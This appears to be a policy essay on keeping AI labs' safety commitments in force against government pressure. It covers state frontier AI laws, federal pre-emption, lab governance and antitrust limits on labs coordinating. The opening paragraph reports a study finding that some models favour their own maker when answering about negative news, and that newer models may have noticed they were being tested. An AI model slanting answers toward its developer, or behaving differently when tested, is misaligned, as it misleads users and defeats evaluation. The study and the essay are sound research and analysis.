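A model can also favour its own maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, asking about the stories in 25 different ways. Other AI models scored how favourable the replies were. The study then checked whether each company's models treated that company more favourably than expected, given how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15,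 DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect.

These effects are small for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newest models of all four companies showed the least favouritism, though they may have detected that they were being tested. The finding still matters for neutrality because some of the labs' controversies are now partisan. A model that gave a gentle account of its maker's quarrel with Trump would be taking a political side, and a test built on questions about abortion and guns would not reveal this. Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether the companies had intended the effect, and suggest that labs train their models to disclose the conflict of interest.

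### Harvard's policy of restraint

Harvard is the best-known organisation to adopt a form of neutrality shortly before a hostile government took office. In May 2024, after months of anger over its leaders' statements on Hamas's attack on Israel and the war in Gaza, the university announced it would stop commenting officially on public matters outside its core function. Casey and Ginsburg wrote that Harvard had adopted the Kalven Report "in substance".

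Neutrality did not protect Harvard. In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded changes to the university's governance, hiring and admissions, and an outside audit of the range of viewpoints on campus. Harvard publicly refused on 14 April, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants.

Judge Allison Burroughs, an Obama appointee, ruled for Harvard in September 2025. She found that the government had retaliated against the university for protected speech, attached unconstitutional conditions to its funding and skipped steps that civil rights law requires before an agency cuts funding. The government said it was acting against antisemitism. Burroughs agreed that Harvard should have handled antisemitism better, but she saw little connection between that failure and the research that lost its grants, and called the government's reason a "smokescreen". The government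 appealed.

Defenders of neutrality can reply that Harvard's policy came late and was narrow. Harvard had commented on public events for years and stopped only when commenting became painful. Casey and Ginsburg warned in 2024 that a change of policy at such a moment could look self-interested. The policy also covered only official statements, while the government complained about whom Harvard hired and admitted and how it handled protests. A lab would be doing the same if it adopted a rule on speech but left its money, appointments and products as they were.

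The experience of two other universities gives the reply some support. Northwestern, which Casey and Ginsburg also list among the recent adopters of neutrality, had about $790 million frozen in April 2025. The University of Chicago, which had followed its rule since 1967, had no comparable freeze that year. But three universities are too few to settle the question, and Harvard's fame and wealth made it an attractive target whatever its policy on statements.

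The government froze Harvard's funding after the university refused to let it supervise teaching and hiring. Even a perfectly neutral university would presumably have refused, and an official who wanted control would have been just as annoyed. Anthropic was in much the same position when it refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models.

### Companies that stayed out of politics

Walmart is a modest example of a company that declined to take sides and suffered little. In April 2021 hundreds of companies and executives signed a newspaper advertisement against restrictions on voting. Walmart did not, and its chief executive told employees, "We are not in the business of partisan politics." Newspapers singled out the companies that hadn't signed, but no government is known to have punished Walmart for not signing. Delta Air Lines had criticised Georgia's new voting law, and the state's Republican-led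 House voted to end a tax break on jet fuel. The state Senate didn't take up the bill, so Delta lost little by speaking out.

Companies that speak out don't always suffer for it either. In 2015, Apple's Tim Cook condemned state "religious freedom" laws as discriminatory, and Casey and Ginsburg found no sign of a major backlash.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is closer to an AI lab, because its whole business depends on rules that the parties dispute. In September 2020 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company would stay out of political causes unrelated to its mission, and about 5 per cent of the staff accepted an offer to leave. In June 2023, under Biden, the SEC sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange. The agency dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office.

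The SEC also sued other exchanges, under a legal theory that applied to all of them, so its lawsuit against Coinbase is not good evidence of retaliation. The lawsuit does show that staying out of unrelated causes gives a company little protection when the parties disagree about its main business. Coinbase apparently drew that conclusion, since it became one of the largest backers of Fairshake, a super PAC network that supports politicians friendly to cryptocurrency.

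Examples like these are biased towards failure, because reporters rarely write about a company that kept quiet and was left alone. A fairer test would follow many companies without party ties through several changes of party control and compare their contracts, fines and merger approvals with those of companies that took sides. No frontier lab is known to have adopted a rule that covers speech, money, appointments and products together, so the earlier assumption that a neutral lab's commitments have a high chance of surviving remains a guess.

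### Objections to neutrality

Neutrality doesn't require a lab to have no policies. Some critics think a lab can't be neutral about safety because the parties disagree about it, and they are partly right, since some policies will please one party more. But AI safety still has supporters in both parties, and a lab can show that it adopted a commitment before the parties took positions on it and applied it to both. Anthropic can point to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which date from Biden's presidency. If the parties one day divide cleanly over safety, this evidence will persuade fewer people, and a neutral lab will have to choose between its commitment and its reputation for neutrality.

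A more serious moral objection is that neutrality can mean tolerating abuse. Jamie Kalven, whose father chaired the Chicago committee, described how the genocide in Darfur led students there to want the university to sell its holdings in companies that did business in Sudan. The Kalven Report set the terms of that debate, and in 2007 the university decided not to sell. Michael Roth, the president of Wesleyan University, has called reliance on the report cowardly.

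The objection is weaker when the abuse would involve a lab's own models. Refusing to supply a tool for mass surveillance is a decision about what to sell, and it doesn't favour a party if the lab would refuse every government. The Kalven Report's exception for activities that conflict with paramount social values allows this refusal. Stigler's stricter version doesn't, which is a good reason for a lab to reject it. The objection is stronger when a government does something terrible without the lab's help. A neutral lab would then say nothing as a company, although its employees could protest, and its silence might comfort the officials responsible. Given that drawback, a lab's leaders could reasonably decide that some abuses are bad enough to justify breaking the rule.

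Neutrality may also seem pointless when a lab's opponents decide whether it counts as neutral, as they did with Anthropic. A hostile official can always find an employee who donated to a candidate the official opposes.

But the official also has to persuade others, including members of the same party, judges and the next administration. That is easier when the lab's president has given millions to one side or its policy team comes mostly from one White House. Neutrality removes some of that evidence, even if it never changes the official's mind.

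The law also offers some help to an organisation that officials have wrongly labelled as partisan. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police officer had picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he supported the candidate. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even though he had taken no part in the campaign, because his claim depended on the government's motive. Heffernan was a public employee, and the Court has not said whether the same rule applies to contractors. If it does, a neutral lab could challenge a punishment for loyalties it never had, though it would still need evidence of what the officials believed.

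## Other ways to make commitments outlast a government

Even a neutral lab would have had to answer the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", so a lasting commitment needs support beyond neutrality. One way to judge a form of support is to ask who would have to agree before a lab could drop the commitment. Usage restrictions are hardly safer than a lab's own framework by this test, because the only other party whose agreement is needed is a customer who may want them gone.

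### What the state laws make compulsory

Under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a legislature and a governor must also agree to change the commitments. New York and Illinois use California's computing and revenue thresholds. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
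|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework that the lab must follow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
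| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These duties resemble several of the promises seven companies made to Biden in 2023. A lab must describe how it tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The state can fine a lab for breaking its own framework. None of the laws requires a lab to pause development or forbid military uses.

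California also protects the employees who would notice if a lab broke its safety commitments. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a safety employee who sues over retaliation need only show that reporting a danger contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

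The Illinois audits deal with commitments that a lab keeps on paper but stops following. The auditor must have no financial interest in the lab, must see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law. The lab must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have run an audit.

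The fines are small. At an annualised revenue of $47 billion, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eleven minutes. Bad publicity would probably deter a large lab more than the fines.

State laws can also change quickly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the first version outright. It adopted California's thresholds but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline.

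SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. For example, a contract might require the lab to keep secret an incident that it would otherwise have to report. The exception is probably narrow because the conflict must be strict, but where it applies, the lab and the agency can again set the duty aside by themselves.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

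The larger danger to the state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. One act of Congress could remove the duties in all three states.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws in three steps, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission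 has the power to override state laws.

By the end of November none of these steps had become a statute, so the three frontier laws still stood. But Colorado's experience suggests that a state may weaken its own law before a court rules. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the original law since they passed it.

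In Congress, the main proposals come from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating frontier developers for three years. It also included provisions on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it pre-empted state law.

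Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

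A pre-emption law now needs support from both parties. From January it would have to pass two Democratic chambers, with some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60, and then get Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard could follow.

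Whether such a standard would protect commitments depends on who enforces it. Under the July bill, an under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary would write the rules and license the organisations that assess the largest labs. Those organisations would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to opinion. Depending on its attitude to a lab, an administration could use these powers against it or neglect them. If the law also barred stricter state rules, federal neglect might leave labs with few effective duties anywhere.

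The bill offers some protection against both problems. State attorneys general who opt in could enforce its penalties, which reach $1 million per violation per day, so one party would rarely control all the enforcers. The commerce secretary could halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Federal officials could not restrict a model over such a risk in any other way. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have had clearer means of contesting the withdrawal of its models, at least if the government had cited such a risk as its reason.

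### What company structure can block

Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This lets directors turn down profitable business for safety reasons but doesn't require them to. Shareholders can usually end this status by majority vote.

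Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore replace directors who abandon the company's mission, but they don't sign contracts, and a chief executive could drop a usage restriction long before new directors arrived. The trust was in place when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and may well have agreed with the decision. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

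OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. This power is stronger than the trust's, because the committee can act on a particular model. However, all but one of the foundation's first directors also sat on the company's board, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. The committee oversees model safety, and it may have no say over a surveillance clause in a defence contract. The attorneys general who oversee the arrangement are elected politicians, and both were Democrats when they approved it.

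Anthropic's planned share offering would give officials a new way to hurt the company, by driving down its share price, as Nixon's allies did to the *Washington Post*. The founders' voting majority should let them withstand that pressure, as Katharine Graham's family did, but the commitment would still depend on their resolve.

The offering would also make it easier to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Delaware normally allows such lawsuits only from shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company, which would have been about $19 billion of shares at Anthropic's May valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. These lawsuits would be hard to win, because judges give directors wide discretion over how to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. A clearer advantage is that investors can sue a listed company for misleading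 statements, which makes it riskier to advertise a safety practice that has lapsed.

### Help from rivals

Many people who had no duty to help Anthropic supported it in court. In March 2026, more than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a brief in a personal capacity. Retired military leaders and former security officials also filed briefs.

Four technology trade associations made the commercial case in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They explained that many of their members used Claude in products they sold to the government, or to help create those products. These companies had to work out whether to rebuild the products from social media posts and shifting official statements. The associations warned that technology companies might decide government business was no longer worth the risk. Judge Lin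 cited their California brief when she first ruled for Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*), but the D.C. Circuit majority was not persuaded.

Filing through an association also protects companies that might fear retaliation if they filed alone. The associations were defending fair procurement, though, and could have made the same arguments for a supplier with no safety restrictions. Their help makes it harder for the government to destroy a lab that refuses a demand, but it doesn't stop a rival from taking the lost contract, as OpenAI did within hours.

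To avoid a restriction, the government needs only one supplier willing to work without it. If four labs could each do the work, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of insisting on the restriction, the chance of all four insisting would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The labs could raise that chance by promising one another to insist, but such a promise would be legally risky under US antitrust law.

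The Supreme Court decided a similar case in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did after about two weeks. The Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though better pay might have improved the defence of the poor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it had rejected the engineers' argument that their agreement not to compete on price was legal because cheap work would endanger the public.

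The labs could reply that they wanted limits on surveillance, not more money, which is a real difference. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted equal treatment. But those residents were customers with no business to gain, whereas the labs compete to sell to the Pentagon, partly on terms of use. An agreement would also give an administration that resented the restriction a respectable reason to sue. After AT&T's experience, the labs could expect great difficulty proving that the reason was a pretext.

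Antitrust law allows other kinds of cooperation. Competitors may lobby together and file joint briefs, because the Constitution protects petitions to the government. Each lab may also adopt a restriction that its rivals already have, as long as it decides on its own. Congress can also create exceptions, as it did in 2015 when it let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. A similar exception for safety research would be easier to justify than one for refusing a customer, since sharing test results takes nothing away from buyers.

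### Customers and regulators in several countries

A lab that answers to several governments can't satisfy them all by dropping a safety practice that one dislikes. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading American labs. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models and report incidents, regardless of US policy.

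The European law is in some ways stronger than the American state laws. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold, so it can cover the recent Claude models that California's law does not. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $1.4 billion for a company with $47 billion in yearly revenue.

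The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, so it would not have helped Anthropic keep its two restrictions. Foreign customers give a lab income that the Pentagon can't cancel, but the US government can still use export controls to cut the lab off from them. American labs' headquarters, senior staff and many of their data centres are also under US jurisdiction. Spreading a business across countries therefore protects safety testing much better than it protects usage restrictions. It also exposes the lab to more governments, any of which may want a safeguard removed.

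### Whether this escapes democratic control

A critic could object that these arrangements help a private company resist the government that voters chose. The objection is weak against a statute, because elected legislators wrote it and their successors can repeal it in public. It is stronger against a trust, whose members nobody outside the company elected. Still, a trust governs only its own company, and Congress can override that company's wishes by law.

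The objection is strongest against spreading a lab across countries. European officials answer to European voters, and an American could reasonably resent their influence over an American company. More importantly, society may one day need a government to stop a lab. If a lab had moved beyond the US government's reach to protect its safety commitments, an emergency order against one of its dangerous models might also fail. Measures that slow officials down and make them give reasons are safer than measures that leave them powerless, which is a reason to prefer statutes and courts to any plan that moves a lab out of its government's reach.

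### Measures that both parties have backed

A commitment is hardest to undo when both parties have voted for it, because the next government would then have to reverse its own party's position. Both parties have voted for several AI measures since 2025.

| Measure | Support from both parties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, against sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes | House 409–2, Senate unanimous | Law since May 2025 |
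| Removal of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill | Senate 99–1 | Ban removed in July 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for compulsory federal testing of advanced AI | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State House 110–0, state Senate 52–5 | Law since July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced in July 2026 |

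The laws on fake images are the least informative about frontier safety. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another bill, from the Democratic senator Richard Durbin, that would let victims of sexually explicit fakes sue. The bill passed the Republican-led Senate in January 2026, but almost everyone opposes that abuse, and banning it doesn't require a lab to delay a model.

The 99–1 vote is better evidence, because senators of both parties refused to stop states from regulating AI. But many of them were defending their states' rights rather than any particular safety rule. The vote also didn't bind the president, who issued an order against state AI laws five months later.

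The Illinois law is the strongest example because it turns a lab's promises into legal duties with outside audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists eleven Republican sponsors, including the party's leaders in both chambers. The bill received 110 votes in the House, where Democrats had only 78 seats, so at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans must have voted for it. Republicans could not have blocked the bill, so they gave up little by supporting it, but they did not disown it afterwards. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the audits and reporting deadlines without complaint.

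Even this law drew partisan rhetoric. At the signing, the Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI was more conciliatory and endorsed the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

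The parties have agreed mainly on testing, audits and incident reports. SB 53, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all exempt lawful federal activity, so they don't protect the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon wanted removed. Congress could write those limits into law for the Pentagon itself, so that a supplier would not have to insist on them.
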